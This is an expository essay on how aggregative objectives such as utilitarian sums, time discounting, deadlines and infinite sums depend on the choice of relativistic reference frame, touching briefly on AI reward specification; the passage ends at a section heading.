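# Frame dependence of aggregative objectives and what it means for specifying AI goals

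## Adding up value in space and time: the basic ideas

A history is everything that ever happens in a world. An aggregative objective is a rule that ranks histories by combining the values of all the events in them. The best-known example is classical utilitarianism, which adds up the happiness of everyone who ever lives. Economists use the same form to compare the long-run effects of policies, as do engineers who train an AI system to maximise a score summed over time steps. These rules often refer to when things happen, but according to special relativity, published in 1905, there is no single correct way to assign times to events that lie far apart. A ranking can therefore depend on a choice of coordinates that the author of the rule never meant to make.

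Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, sets the idea out by attaching each valuable event to a point x in spacetime, the four-dimensional collection of all places at all times. A stubbed toe goes to the place and time of the stubbing. A whole life, if one treats it as a single event, might go to the birth, or to the midpoint of all the positions the person ever occupied. A value function V then gives each point a number, the value of whatever happens there. In the simplest case the score of a history is

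U = Σ w(x) V(x),

where the sum runs over all the points that carry value and w(x) is the weight of the value at x.

The formula has three parts. V specifies what is good or bad about an event, and the weight w specifies how much that counts. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, call a theory additive if it scores an outcome by a weighted sum over "value locations", which may be persons, stages of a person's life or positions in spacetime, and impartial if every location has the same weight. A discount rate gives later value less weight, so a theory that uses one is not impartial in this sense. The third part is the order in which values are added, or the region over which they are added. This choice doesn't affect the sum of a finite list of numbers, but it can change the result for an infinite one.

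Any of these parts can depend on the choice of coordinates. V can when a rule counts value per second, w can when it uses a date, and the order of addition can when one starts nearby and works outwards. If none of them does, and there are finitely many valuable events, everyone who applies the rule gets the same total because everyone counts the same events.

### Reference frames

Events have no positions or times until someone assigns them relative to some body. *Notes to Absolute and Relational Space and Motion* (Huggett, Hoefer and Read, 2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the northeast corner of the Eiffel Tower as an example. If we label that corner (0, 0, 0, 0) at a chosen moment, draw three perpendicular axes from it, and measure in kilometres and hours, every event gets three position coordinates and a time. (The reader has to imagine Paris as a large asteroid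 far from everything else, so that rotation and gravity can be ignored.) We could equally well measure from a rocket drifting past with its engines off, but events would then get different coordinates, and the tower would be moving while the rocket stayed at rest.

Physicists call both assignments inertial because, in each, a body free of outside forces moves in a straight line at constant speed. This is not true of axes fixed to a spinning body. From here on, a reference frame means the times and positions that an observer moving at constant velocity assigns to events, and a boost means a change from one frame to another that is moving relative to it.

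For Newton's physics the boost is simple. If the second frame moves at speed v along the x-axis of the first, then

x' = x − vt, t' = t.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Space and Time* explains that this Galilean transformation preserves lengths, durations and simultaneity. It does not preserve sameness of place over time. A passenger who sleeps for an hour on a train stays in one place in the train's frame but travels a hundred kilometres in the ground's frame. The transformation would not affect an objective that depended only on when things happen and not on where.

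Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, asked what it means to give a time to an event far away from one's own clock. His answer was a procedure. Send a flash of light from clock A to clock B and let B reflect it. The clocks agree if B's reading at the reflection lies halfway between A's readings at departure and return. Einstein combined this definition with two postulates, that the laws of physics are the same in every frame and that light travels at the same speed whatever the motion of its source, and derived a new boost. With time in years and distance in light-years, so that the speed of light c equals 1, it reads

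t' = γ(t − vx), x' = γ(x − vt), γ = 1/√(1 − v²).

This is the Lorentz transformation in one space dimension. A flash of light that obeys x = t also obeys x' = t', so its speed is the same in both frames. Because of the term vx in the first equation, the time of an event in the new frame depends on where the event is.

Suppose a spaceship leaves a planet at v = 0.6, six tenths of the speed of light, which makes γ equal to 1.25. After ten years in the planet's frame, the ship is six light-years away and its clock shows 1.25 × (10 − 0.6 × 6) = 8 years. Moving clocks run slow by the factor γ, an effect called time dilation. It also applies to the planet's clock, which reaches eight years after 1.25 × 8 = 10 years in the ship's frame. Each clock can run slow in the other's frame because the two frames differ on which distant events happen at the same time.

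The order of events can change too. Let event A happen at t = 0 and x = 0, and event B one year later and five light-years away. In a frame moving towards B at v = 0.6, B's time is 1.25 × (1 − 0.6 × 5) = −2.5 years, so B happens two and a half years before A. At v = 0.2 the two are simultaneous. The order reverses only if v is greater than t/x, and since v must stay below 1, this can happen only to events separated by more light-years than years.

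Observers can disagree about simultaneity even at low speeds. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, γ is effectively 1, but the term vx grows with distance and is about four days for a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away. Two people who pass each other in the street therefore disagree by days about what is happening there "now". This has little practical importance for a rule that dates only events on Earth, but an aggregative objective in its general form also covers the distant galaxy.

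Philosophers dispute whether Einstein's halfway rule is a convention, since one could set the distant clock by some other fraction of the light's round trip and still predict every experiment correctly. According to Read (2023), in *Special Relativity*, David Malament's 1977 proof persuaded most philosophers that the rule is not a convention. Malament showed that, under a few further conditions, it gives the only simultaneity relation one can define from a single observer's path and the structure of possible light signals. Harvey Brown objects that the actual world contains many observers, and Read agrees. If they are right, a rule that refers to the time of distant events depends on two choices, a velocity and a way of setting the clocks.

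### What all observers share

Although times and distances vary from frame to frame, one combination of them does not. For two events separated by a time Δt and a distance Δx, the spacetime interval is

s² = Δx² − Δt².

Substituting the Lorentz transformation into the right-hand side multiplies it by γ²(1 − v²), which equals 1. In the spaceship example, the right-hand side for departure and arrival is 36 − 100 = −64 in the planet's frame and 0 − 64 = −64 in the ship's frame.

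A negative interval means that a clock can travel from one event to the other. The time the clock records along its path is its proper time, which for steady motion equals √(Δt² − Δx²), here eight years. For a path with bends, one adds up the proper times of the pieces. If the ship turns round at once and comes home at the same speed, a traveller on board ages sixteen years and a twin on the planet ages twenty. Observers in every frame agree on both figures. The gap depends on "how long the world-lines are, not how bent", a phrase Read takes from Tim Maudlin, where a world-line is a path through spacetime. Read describes a version without acceleration, in which three people move steadily and the outbound traveller hands over a clock reading to an inbound one, and the gap is the same.

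A strong enough acceleration will disrupt the mechanism of any real clock, so that it no longer keeps proper time. The same would apply to a brain or a processor if an objective used one to measure how long an experience lasts.

When the interval is positive, no clock or signal can get from one event to the other. The events are simultaneous in some frame, and s is their distance in that frame. When the interval is zero, only a signal moving at the speed of light can connect the events. The future light cone of an event contains all events that a signal sent from it at light speed or slower can reach, and the past light cone contains all events from which such a signal could have arrived. Whether one event lies in another's future light cone is the same in every frame, and so is the order of any two events related in this way, so all observers agree that causes precede their effects. Observers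 also agree on which events occur, on the proper time along every path, and on the four-dimensional volume of a region of spacetime, because a boost stretches a region in one direction by the same factor as it squeezes it in another.

Physicists call this agreement invariance. Something is invariant under a group of transformations if none of them changes it. A set of transformations is a group if doing any two in succession is equivalent to doing a single one in the set, and if each has an inverse in the set. Einstein showed that boosts along a line form a group. A boost of v followed by a boost of w is equivalent to a single boost of (v + w)/(1 + vw), so two boosts of 0.6 make one of about 0.88. Adding rotations and boosts in other directions gives the Lorentz group, and "Lorentz invariant" means unchanged by every transformation in that group.

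One always has to say which group of transformations an invariance claim refers to. Read works through the growth law dr/dt = kr, whose solutions are the curves r = Ae^(kt). Shifting such a curve in time gives another solution with a different A, but applying a Galilean boost, which subtracts vt from r, gives a curve that no longer solves the equation. So invariance under time shifts is not evidence of invariance under boosts, as exponential discounting will also show.

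Read also distinguishes passive transformations, which relabel the same history with new coordinates, from active ones, which keep the coordinates and change how things move. Boosting everything at once produces no new physical situation, because relativity has no standard of rest for the universe to move against. Boosting one planet but not its neighbours is a real change, and someone might have reasons to care about it. An objective is frame dependent when a passive change of frame changes its verdicts on the same histories.

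### Relative facts and different descriptions

*On the Fundamental Theorem of the Theory of Relativity* (2016) calls a quantity absolute if it is the same in every admissible coordinate system, and relative otherwise. By this definition, simultaneity was absolute for Newton and became relative with Einstein because the class of admissible systems changed. If events A and B are five light-years apart in space and one year apart in time, "B happened before A" is relative because it is true in some frames and false in others, and no further fact determines which frame is right.

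Often, though, observers in different frames agree on a fact and differ only in how they explain it. In John Bell's example, which Read discusses at length, two rockets joined by a fragile thread start together and follow identical programmes of acceleration. According to an observer who stays behind, the gap between the rockets is constant and the thread breaks because moving objects contract. In the front rocket's frame, the rear rocket lags, while in the rear rocket's frame, the front rocket pulls ahead. All the observers agree that the thread breaks. Maudlin considers explanations that depend on the frame misleading and wants explanations from the geometry of spacetime alone. A minority of metaphysicians, the fragmentalists, instead hold that the mutually incompatible frame-relative facts are all part of reality.

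The twin paradox includes both kinds of case. Huggett and Hoefer call the difference in the twins' ages intrinsic, and the mutual slowing of two clocks in steady relative motion "merely perspectival" (*Notes to Absolute and Relational Theories of Space and Motion*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015).

An objective is frame-dependent if its ranking of the agent's options differs between frames. A formula that mentions time can still give the same ranking in every frame. One example is the rule "add up all value later than the moment of choice", applied to a finite world. Frames disagree about which distant events count as later, so the totals differ. But an agent can affect only events in its future light cone, and these come after the choice in every frame. Events outside the light cone are the same whichever option the agent picks, so they cancel when the options are compared, and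 the ranking is the same in every frame. If the rule instead counts only value within ten years of the choice, the ranking is no longer guaranteed to be the same, because frames can disagree about which events in the light cone fall within the limit.

### Unstated clocks and arbitrary clocks

Read opens with the example of Newton's death, which fell in 1726 on one of the two calendars then used in Europe and in 1727 on the other. "Newton died before 1727" therefore has no definite truth value until a calendar is specified. An objective can be incomplete in the same way. Wilkinson considers a rule that adds up value outwards from a starting point in order of distance, where distance is given by d² = Δx² + Δt². The size of Δt depends on the velocity of the reference frame used to measure it, and the formula doesn't specify one, so Wilkinson concludes that the rule as written cannot compare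 any histories.

We can fill the gap by stipulating which time Δt refers to. One option is the time measured by the agent who makes the judgement. The rule then gives verdicts, but they vary with the agent's velocity, so an outcome that was worse can become better if the agent speeds up. Wilkinson finds this absurd even by the standards of people who accept moral relativism about cultures. Another option is time in the rest frame of the Earth. Observers on any rocket can convert to Earth time, so they all reach the same verdict. *What is a reference frame in General Relativity? (2023)* distinguishes a coordinate system, which is a set of mathematical variables, from a reference frame, which some physical system embodies. Using Earth time moves from the first to the second, because it ties the variable t to a planet. The rule is now complete, but the choice of clock is arbitrary unless there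 is a reason to choose the Earth.

According to *Space, Time and Coordinates in a Rotating World* (2010), coordinates only label events, and people choose among them on pragmatic grounds. The Gregorian calendar replaced the Julian, for example, because it matches the seasons better. Physicists can choose coordinates for convenience because their predictions come out the same either way. With a frame-dependent objective, the choice of clock determines which history ranks higher, and convenience is a poor reason for ranking one history above another. The objective therefore needs to define its clock and, if the choice is arbitrary, also needs a justification for it, which more precise wording can't provide.

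An aggregative objective can depend on the reference frame in two ways. In a finite world, the score depends on the frame when a discount rate, a deadline or a duration ties it to the time coordinates of events. In an infinite world, the score can depend on the frame even if every event has equal weight. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, notes that modern cosmology allows for infinitely many happy and sad people, and hence infinite positive and infinite negative value in one world. A plain sum is then undefined, and a rule that gets an answer by adding in a particular order may need a frame to fix that order.

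## Durations, deadlines and discounting in a finite world

Counting finitely many valuable events gives the same total in every frame. But most good and bad things last for a while, and an objective that accounts for this needs a measure of duration.

### Whose clock measures an experience

Let hᵢ(τ) be the welfare that subject i gains per second when i's own clock reads τ. The total

U = Σᵢ ∫ hᵢ(τ) dτ

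adds up everyone's welfare over their own proper time. All observers agree on proper times, so they agree on U. An observer who uses her own clock for everybody gets

U_clock = Σᵢ ∫ hᵢ(τ) γᵢ dτ,

where γᵢ is the time-dilation factor of subject i in her frame, because each second of i's life takes γᵢ seconds on her clock. If she adds up "pain per second on my clock", someone who flies past at 0.6 of the speed of light counts 1.25 times as much as someone in the next chair. To the person flying past, it is the one in the chair who counts for more.

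We can easily write such a rule without mentioning a clock. For example, we could rate each moment by how well everyone alive at that moment is doing, then integrate the ratings over time to get U_clock. "Everyone alive at that moment" is a set of simultaneous events, which depends on the frame.

A thought experiment about two brain implants illustrates the problem. Two patients are in comas but conscious, and each has an implant that waits ten minutes. One implant then causes an instant of euphoria every second, and the other an instant of discomfort every second. Their strengths are set so that together the implants make the world neither better nor worse. It also seems that the world would be better if the discomfort started ten minutes later.

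Suppose the patients are on two spaceships that pass each other at 87 per cent of the speed of light (γ = 2), and both implants go in as the ships pass. By the clock on the euphoric patient's ship, the discomfort starts after twenty minutes and comes only every other second, so the two implants together seem to improve the world. By the other ship's clock, the euphoria is delayed and slowed instead, so together they seem to make the world worse.

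The same problem arises when the experiences aren't instantaneous. Suppose each implant works just once, for five minutes on its own patient's clock. On the euphoric patient's clock, the discomfort lasts ten minutes, so if badness grows with duration on that clock, the pair of experiences is bad overall. Measured from the other ship, the euphoria lasts longer and the pair is good overall. One could say that slowed-down pain is less intense, so that ten minutes of it are only as bad as five at normal speed. But the delay in the original case would still give opposite verdicts.

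If each implant runs for an hour on its patient's clock, there are 3,600 bursts of euphoria and 3,600 of discomfort, and observers on both ships agree on these numbers. Five minutes of proper time are likewise five minutes for everyone. With U as the objective, the pair of implants is neutral in every frame. This is a much simpler solution than concluding that the universe has a true state of rest that no experiment can reveal.

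The remaining premise is that delaying discomfort is an improvement. In a finite world, a delay changes an undiscounted total only if it changes how much discomfort there is. If the patient will die one day after the operation, a ten-minute delay prevents 600 bursts, and all observers agree on that number. If the implant runs for its full hour anyway, the delay prevents nothing, and a preference for it must come from a discount rate or a deadline. In a world that lasts for ever, a permanent improvement now and the same improvement in a thousand years both add up to infinity. A defender of the premise can point to this case, but the difficulty comes from infinite sums and doesn't arise in a finite world.

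### Clock time and felt time

A mind can run fast or slow compared with a clock that travels with it. If a computer simulated a human brain at a thousand times its normal speed, the simulated person might live through a thousand hours while the computer's clock advanced by one. If that person were in pain the whole time, would it count as one hour of pain or a thousand?

*Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2025) argues that how long a pain feels makes no difference in itself to how bad it is. What matters is the pain's objective duration, which Mogensen identifies with its proper time. The question matters for digital minds because electronic circuits can signal millions of times faster than neurons. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom relied partly on felt duration when they argued in 2021 that digital minds might one day have most of the world's welfare. The question also matters for animals.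 Humans stop seeing a light flicker at about 60 flashes a second, but honeybees and flies still see it at 200 or more, which may mean that they experience more moments per second than we do.

Mogensen asks what felt duration could consist in. It can't be a belief about how much time has passed, because someone who has six minutes of pain is no better off for believing it was five. Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips have developed a theory on which time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to outside events. This would explain why a driver whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop. Mogensen replies that a pain is no worse merely because one's thoughts run faster alongside it. Faster thoughts might make the pain more intense, but then it would be worse because of its intensity.

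Another theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that more frames per second feel like more time. A mind with continuous experience seems possible, and counting frames gives strange results for it. If its whole waking period is one frame, eight hours of pain are no worse for it than one second. Mogensen allows that more frames could make things worse if there were unconscious gaps between them, because more of each hour would then contain pain. But the difference is again one of clock time, and it is limited. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds, closing all the gaps multiplies the pain by 1 + y/x, which is only 2 when frames and gaps are equally long.

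The main opposing argument uses simulations. Suppose we record a woman's nervous system activity throughout her life and later run the recording as a conscious simulation, once in under an hour and once over several decades. Each run feels the same from the inside, so many people judge that each contains the same amount of welfare. Mogensen answers that "feels the same" presupposes a way of pairing the moments of the two runs. If we pair them by the clock, the experiences differ at most moments. If we pair them by felt time, we assume what the argument is meant to prove. If any pairing will do, we can pair each moment t of one second of uniform pain with the moment 2t of two seconds of it. The two pains then count as feeling the same, even though two seconds of pain are surely worse than one.

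*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis, takes the opposite side. It contrasts a picture of welfare as an amount of value that the universe contains with one in which welfare is valuable only because it is valuable to someone. In the second picture, felt time affects how much welfare there is for a given amount of subject. The thesis also raises the worry that proper time is itself a kind of "time from one's own perspective", so the fact that it is the same for all observers doesn't make it the right measure.

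Both positions have awkward consequences. If value depends on clock time, the operator of a happy simulation could double its value by halving the processor's speed, and nobody inside would notice. If value depends on felt time, we need a unit of felt time that applies to flies, people and software, and Mogensen doubts that there is one. He claims only to have shifted the burden of proof, not to have ruled out every theory of felt duration.

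Relativity gives no reason to prefer either measure, because neither depends on the reference frame. Thoughts, frames of experience and steps of a computation are events, and all observers count the same number of them. Motion also slows a brain and a wristwatch by the same factor, so the travelling twin who ages sixteen years instead of twenty feels sixteen years pass.

### Discounting by date

A discount rate brings the date of an event into its weight. At 1 per cent a year, compounded continuously, the weight of value at time t is

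w = e^(−0.01t),

so a benefit 100 years away counts for 0.368 of the same benefit today. Economists discount welfare in this way, as engineers do the future reward of an AI agent.

Philosophers mostly reject discounting future welfare. Parfit (1981), in *An attack on the social discount rate*, pointed out that at an annual rate of 5 per cent, effects on people's welfare next year count for more than a thousand times as much as effects in 200 years. In his view, "a mere difference in timing is in itself morally neutral". This objection doesn't depend on relativity, but Pivato (2023), in *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, develops another that does, crediting it in part to Wilkinson and the economist Tyler Cowen.

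An agent at the origin can bring about one of two equal benefits. Benefit A would occur at the origin in 100 years, and benefit B would occur 50 light-years away in 101 years. She can reach both with signals slower than light. The table compares her frame with the frame of someone who passes her as she chooses, travelling towards B at a tenth of the speed of light.

| | Date in the agent's frame | Weight | Date in the moving frame | Weight |
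|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit A | 100 years | 0.368 | 100.5 years | 0.366 |
| Benefit B | 101 years | 0.364 | 96.5 years | 0.381 |

Judged by her own clock, the agent should choose A. The traveller uses the same discount rate and agrees with her on everything that would happen, but thinks she should choose B. The order of A and B reverses at 0.02 times the speed of light, which is the difference in their dates divided by the difference in their distances (1 year over 50 light-years).

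The Lorentz transformation shows what the traveller is doing. If we replace t' by γ(t − vx), the traveller's weight with discount rate δ becomes

e^(−δt') = e^(−δγt) · e^(δγvx).

In the coordinates of the agent's home, the traveller discounts at 1.005 per cent a year and gives outcomes about 0.1 per cent more weight for every light-year in the direction of travel. Nobody who wrote "discount at 1 per cent a year" would have had this extra weight in mind.

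Observers can rank two benefits differently even when both occur in the same place. Suppose we can have one unit of benefit on Earth now or three units on Earth in a century. Discounted at 1 per cent a year by Earth's clock, the later benefit is worth 3 × 0.368 = 1.10, more than the one unit available now. In the frame of a ship moving at 0.6 times the speed of light, the same century takes 125 years, so the later benefit is worth only 3 × 0.287 = 0.86. The ranking changes because observers disagree about how long the wait is, though they all agree on which benefit comes first.

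A deadline is a discount that falls from full weight to zero on a single date, and it fails in the same way. Suppose an objective counts only what happens within 100¼ years. In the agent's frame, A meets the deadline and B misses it by nine months. In the moving frame, B meets it with nearly four years to spare and A misses it by three months. A deadline set by one machine's own clock, such as "deliver the cargo before the ship's clock reads ten years", avoids this problem. The delivery happens on the ship's own path, so everyone agrees on what the ship's clock reads when the cargo arrives.

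Pivato considers restricting discounting to the agent's future light cone, but this doesn't remove the frame dependence, because A and B are both in the cone and observers still assign them different times. Discounting for distance as well as time doesn't help either, because distances also vary with the frame.

In Marginal Revolution's *The economics of relativity* (2006), Cowen imagines astronauts who leave at close to the speed of light and return millions of years later, hardly older than when they left. Should we refuse them the fuel for a safe landing because the landing is so far in the future? At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, their lives count for almost nothing by Earth's clock and almost fully by the ship's. Cowen finds it odd to care less about people the faster they travel. He then asks how the astronauts differ from anyone else alive at that distant date, which turns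 the case into an argument against discounting the welfare of future people at all.

### Changing speed and changing one's mind

Economists usually justify the exponential form by an axiom called stationarity, which goes back to Tjalling Koopmans in 1960. Under this axiom, if two streams of welfare share a first term and you prefer one of them, you should still prefer its remainder once that term is over. Someone who satisfies the axiom doesn't reverse a plan merely because time has passed.

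An exponential discounter who moves at constant velocity satisfies stationarity. The ratio of the weights she gives two events is e^(−δΔt), where Δt is the time between them, and this ratio doesn't change as she gets closer to both. But Δt depends on her frame, so Pivato concludes that she satisfies stationarity only if her velocity never changes.

Suppose the agent in the example chooses A, then quickly accelerates towards B to a tenth of the speed of light. She now prefers B, although she has learned nothing and almost no time has passed. When she brakes, she prefers A again. At rest she would accept a 1 per cent smaller benefit to have A instead of B, and while moving she would accept one almost 4 per cent smaller to have B instead of A. Someone who offered her these exchanges at the right moments could take about 5 per cent of the benefit each round and leave her with the option she started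 with.

Everyone on Earth is constantly changing velocity, because the planet moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and reverses direction every six months. If someone always uses the frame she is momentarily in, the date she assigns to an event 50 light-years away in the plane of the orbit therefore shifts by almost two days either way over the year. If two equal benefits, one here and one there, were a day apart, she would change her mind twice a year about which she preferred.

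How serious the reversals are depends on how much stationarity matters. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, says that the axiom has little intuitive appeal and tries to derive it from more intuitive premises. Anyone who sees no reason to obey it need not worry about the reversals, but they lose the usual reason for discounting exponentially and still have to explain why firing an engine should change what is worth doing.

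### Discounting by the interval

Since all observers agree on the spacetime interval, one could discount by that. Pivato calls this Minkowski discounting. The weight of an event at time t and distance x from the agent is

w = e^(−δτ), τ = √(t² − x²),

where τ is the proper time of a steady trip from the agent to the event. Two people who are at the same place when they choose now give every event the same weight, whatever their velocities.

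The weights are peculiar because events close to the edge of the light cone are hardly discounted, no matter how many thousands of years away they are. For example, an event 100 years and 99.5 light-years away has τ = √(10,000 − 9,900.25), or about 10 years. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, its weight is 0.905, the same as for an event at home in ten years, while an event at home in 100 years has weight 0.368.

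This matters because so much of the volume lies near the edge. Suppose value is spread evenly through the region that the agent's signals can reach by the year 1000, a ball with a radius of 1,000 light-years. The outermost 5 per cent of the radius contains 14 per cent of the ball's volume but, at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, about 83 per cent of the total weight for that year. Minkowski discounting therefore gives priority to whatever a very fast ship could only just reach, whereas people usually discount in order to give priority to what is near and soon.

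It also violates stationarity for an agent who never changes speed. Suppose such an agent is choosing between a benefit at home in 42 years and an equal benefit 90 light-years away in 100 years. The intervals are 42 and 43.6 years, so the weights are 0.657 and 0.647, and the agent prefers the benefit at home. Five years later, the home benefit is 37 years away, but the interval to the distant one has shrunk to √(95² − 90²) = 30.4 years. The weights are now 0.691 and 0.738, so the agent prefers the distant benefit.

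In a companion paper, *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime* (2023), Pivato requires that a ranking of social outcomes depend on neither the velocity nor the position of the person making it. Minkowski discounting removes the dependence on velocity but not on position, since people in different places are at different intervals from the same event. For events outside the light cone, the interval is the square root of a negative number, so there is no weight. An agent can ignore such events when choosing, but a rule for ranking whole histories needs to give them some weight.

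### Hazards, duties and named clocks

A discounter can reply that the discount stands for the risk that benefits in the far future never arrive. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that something goes wrong, the probability that all goes well falls exponentially. The risk then comes from a physical process, and time can be measured by a clock that moves with that process.

If the benefits in the example come from machines that break down at a rate of 1 per cent per year of their own time, a machine at home has to last 100 years to deliver A, which has probability 0.368. A probe that leaves now and flies directly to B covers 50 light-years in 101 years, during which its clock advances by √(101² − 50²) = 87.8 years, so it delivers B with probability 0.416. If a machine is instead already in place 50 light-years away, at rest relative to home, our latest news of it is 50 years old. It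 then has to last 151 years from the last moment when we know it was working, which has probability 0.221. Whether B is the better bet depends on which machine delivers it, and observers in all frames agree on the answer. The probe's probability of delivering B equals the Minkowski weight of B, so Minkowski discounting has one natural use, which is to measure the risk on a direct flight.

This reply gives up discounting for time as such. Parfit likewise held that if remote effects are less likely, we should discount them for their improbability, and that many predictions about the far future do not become less likely at a fixed percentage per year. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a positive rate on these grounds against Parfit and the philosopher John Broome, but the resulting rates tend to be lower than those economists infer from people's behaviour. The rate must also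 come from a real process, and no catastrophe ends all value everywhere at the same moment, because it starts somewhere and spreads no faster than light.

Another argument for discounting appeals to what each agent owes to whom. Parents have stronger duties to their own children than to strangers, so different parents can have different aims without contradiction. Perhaps we likewise owe more to people closer to us in time. In his talk *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, Mogensen traces this idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow. The title comes from another economist, Nicholas Stern, who thought no other ethical argument for a positive rate was at all persuasive. Mogensen's paper of the same name discusses Parfit's objection that duties of this kind give no reason to discount grave harms. In 1992, Cowen and Parfit also objected that such ties would at most justify discounting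 by degree of kinship, not by time.

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends a view that does concern time itself. He imagines someone locked in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days and the other 6,000 people in seventy years. Many people he has asked would stop the first. Lloyd concludes that closeness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save, and calls this Robust Temporalism. He also cites a survey by the psychologist Shane Frederick in which the median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives in 100 years to be as good as one that saves 100 lives this year, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 per cent. But 64 per cent of respondents in the same survey said that a death next year and a death in 100 years are equally bad. Lloyd replies that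 two deaths can be equally bad even if our duty to prevent one of them is stronger.

Lloyd uses light cones to explain why time matters. An agent can have duties only about events in her future light cone, which he calls her region of moral concern. The cone of the person in the bunker overlaps more with the cones of people living five days from now than with those of people living seventy years from now. Lloyd suggests that this shared burden creates a special obligation, as friendship does.

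Light cones are the same in every frame, so the proposal might escape the problem. However, Lloyd leaves the objection from relativity for other work and admits that he doesn't yet know how to define the degree of overlap. It is hard to define because, in an unbounded spacetime, the shared and unshared parts of two such cones are both infinite. We could measure both up to some late date, but a date is defined only relative to a frame. A measure that used no frame and treated all places and times alike could depend only on the interval between the two events, because no other quantity for a pair of events is the same in all frames. That would be Minkowski discounting again, perhaps with a different curve. It would also conflict with Lloyd's claim that distance in space doesn't weaken the duty to save, because two people in danger at the same date but at different distances are at different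 intervals from the agent.

The argument from stationarity has less force against Lloyd, because he already accepts that duties can change as time passes. Under a purely exponential discount, saving one person today outweighs saving a billion people far enough in the future. At 1 per cent a year, that is about 2,070 years away if the duty grows in proportion to the number of people. Lloyd finds this incredible, so he lets the discount weight level off above zero, which makes his discounting inconsistent over time. This floor also limits how far observers can disagree. If weights never fall below a fifth, changing frame cannot alter the ratio of two weights by more than a factor of 25.

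The remaining reply is to name a clock and use it for everything. Interstellar trade is one area where we can say which clock is right and why. In the 1970s, Krugman (2010) wrote *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, which he described as "a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject". Suppose a merchant borrows 100 credits at 5 per cent to buy cargo and ships it at 0.6 of the speed of light, so that the voyage takes ten years for the planets and eight for the crew. As Wei (2013) reports in *Economics of interstellar trade*, Krugman argued that she should calculate interest by the planets' clocks, because the cost of tying up money in cargo is the interest it would have earned in a bond on the planet. So she needs to earn 163 credits to break even, not 148. Krugman also showed that interest rates on the trading planets become equal, even though the prices of goods never do.

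Marginal Revolution's *The theory of interstellar trade* (2008) adds a puzzle about savers. Someone could leave a penny in the bank, take a very fast flight and come back a billionaire. At 5 per cent interest this takes about 519 years of planet time, but a traveller with γ around 500 would age only about a year. In effect, savers could use fuel to shorten the wait they experience.

Krugman chooses the planets' clocks because the alternative investment is on the planets. This opportunity-cost argument works as long as the planets hardly move relative to one another. It doesn't help someone who discounts welfare simply because it comes later, since she has no alternative investment to determine which clock to use. If she stipulates Earth's clock, she still needs a reason to choose it.

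### The size of the effect on Earth

None of this makes a practical difference to choices about events on Earth. Two equal benefits on opposite sides of the planet are at most about 12,700 kilometres apart in a straight line. The time between them differs by about a microsecond depending on whether it is measured in the frame of the ground or of a satellite moving at 7.7 kilometres per second. If one benefit comes more than a microsecond before the other, everyone from the ground to low orbit agrees on which to prefer at a given discount rate.

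Over long periods, time dilation matters more than simultaneity, but the effect is still tiny. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a benefit of a trillion dollars in a century is worth 368 billion dollars today. If we use the satellite's frame rather than the ground's, the century becomes one second longer and the present value falls by about 120 dollars. In an airliner's frame, it falls by 13 cents. Measuring pain by the wrong clock also matters little. Ignoring gravity, a headache that lasts for a ten-hour flight is about 12 nanoseconds longer by clocks on the ground than by the passenger's own.

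Pivato agrees that the differences are negligible for everyday decisions, but says that they can become large over an infinite future even at low speeds. The shift in dates grows with distance. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, moving at walking pace shifts the date of an event 10 billion light-years away by 47 years, which changes its weight by a factor of 1.6 at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year. But no signal from us could reach such a place in under 10 billion years, and by then the discount has made the weight so small that it could only break a tie between options.

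The effect matters over interstellar distances and at speeds that are a noticeable fraction of the speed of light. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light-years away. Dates there shift by two hours for a probe leaving at 17 kilometres per second, about the speed of Voyager 1, and by five months for one leaving at a tenth of the speed of light.

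## Infinite worlds and the order of addition

With infinitely many events, even an undiscounted sum may have no value until someone chooses an order in which to add.

Suppose a world contains infinitely many events worth +1 and infinitely many worth −1. We can list them in different orders and keep a running sum.

| Order of events | Running sum | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | alternates for ever |
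| +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, … | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, … | grows without limit |
| −1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, … | −1, −2, −1, −2, −3, −2, … | falls without limit |

All three lists contain every event exactly once. In the second list we use two +1s for each −1, which we can do forever because there are infinitely many of both.

The order can matter even when the sum converges. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … approaches 0.693, but if we take two negative terms after each positive one, the same numbers add up to half as much. Lee, in *A Puzzle about Sums*, asks what this could mean for a physical quantity, since it is hard to believe that the weight of a collection depends on the order in which someone weighs the items. The order makes no difference if either the positive terms or the negative terms have a finite total. When both totals are infinite, we need a reason to prefer one order. Adding events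 by date is an obvious choice, but the dates of distant events depend on the frame.

Allowing infinite numbers as totals doesn't remove the problem. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number ω and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω, so a world with twice as much value everywhere gets twice the total. But the calculation starts from the running sums, which depend on the order of addition. Two sequences of running sums represent the same hyperreal if they agree at a "large" set of positions. One has to stipulate, for every set of positions, whether that set or its complement is large, and a consistent set of these choices is called an ultrafilter. The running sums 1, 0, 1, 0, … equal 1 if the odd positions are large and 0 if the even ones are. Adding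 the same events in the table's second order gives a total of about ω/3.

Ord's method is still useful for comparisons. If one event in a fixed list improves by 7, the total rises by exactly 7 under every ultrafilter. Reordering the list can change the total only if it moves infinitely many terms.

### Infinitarian paralysis

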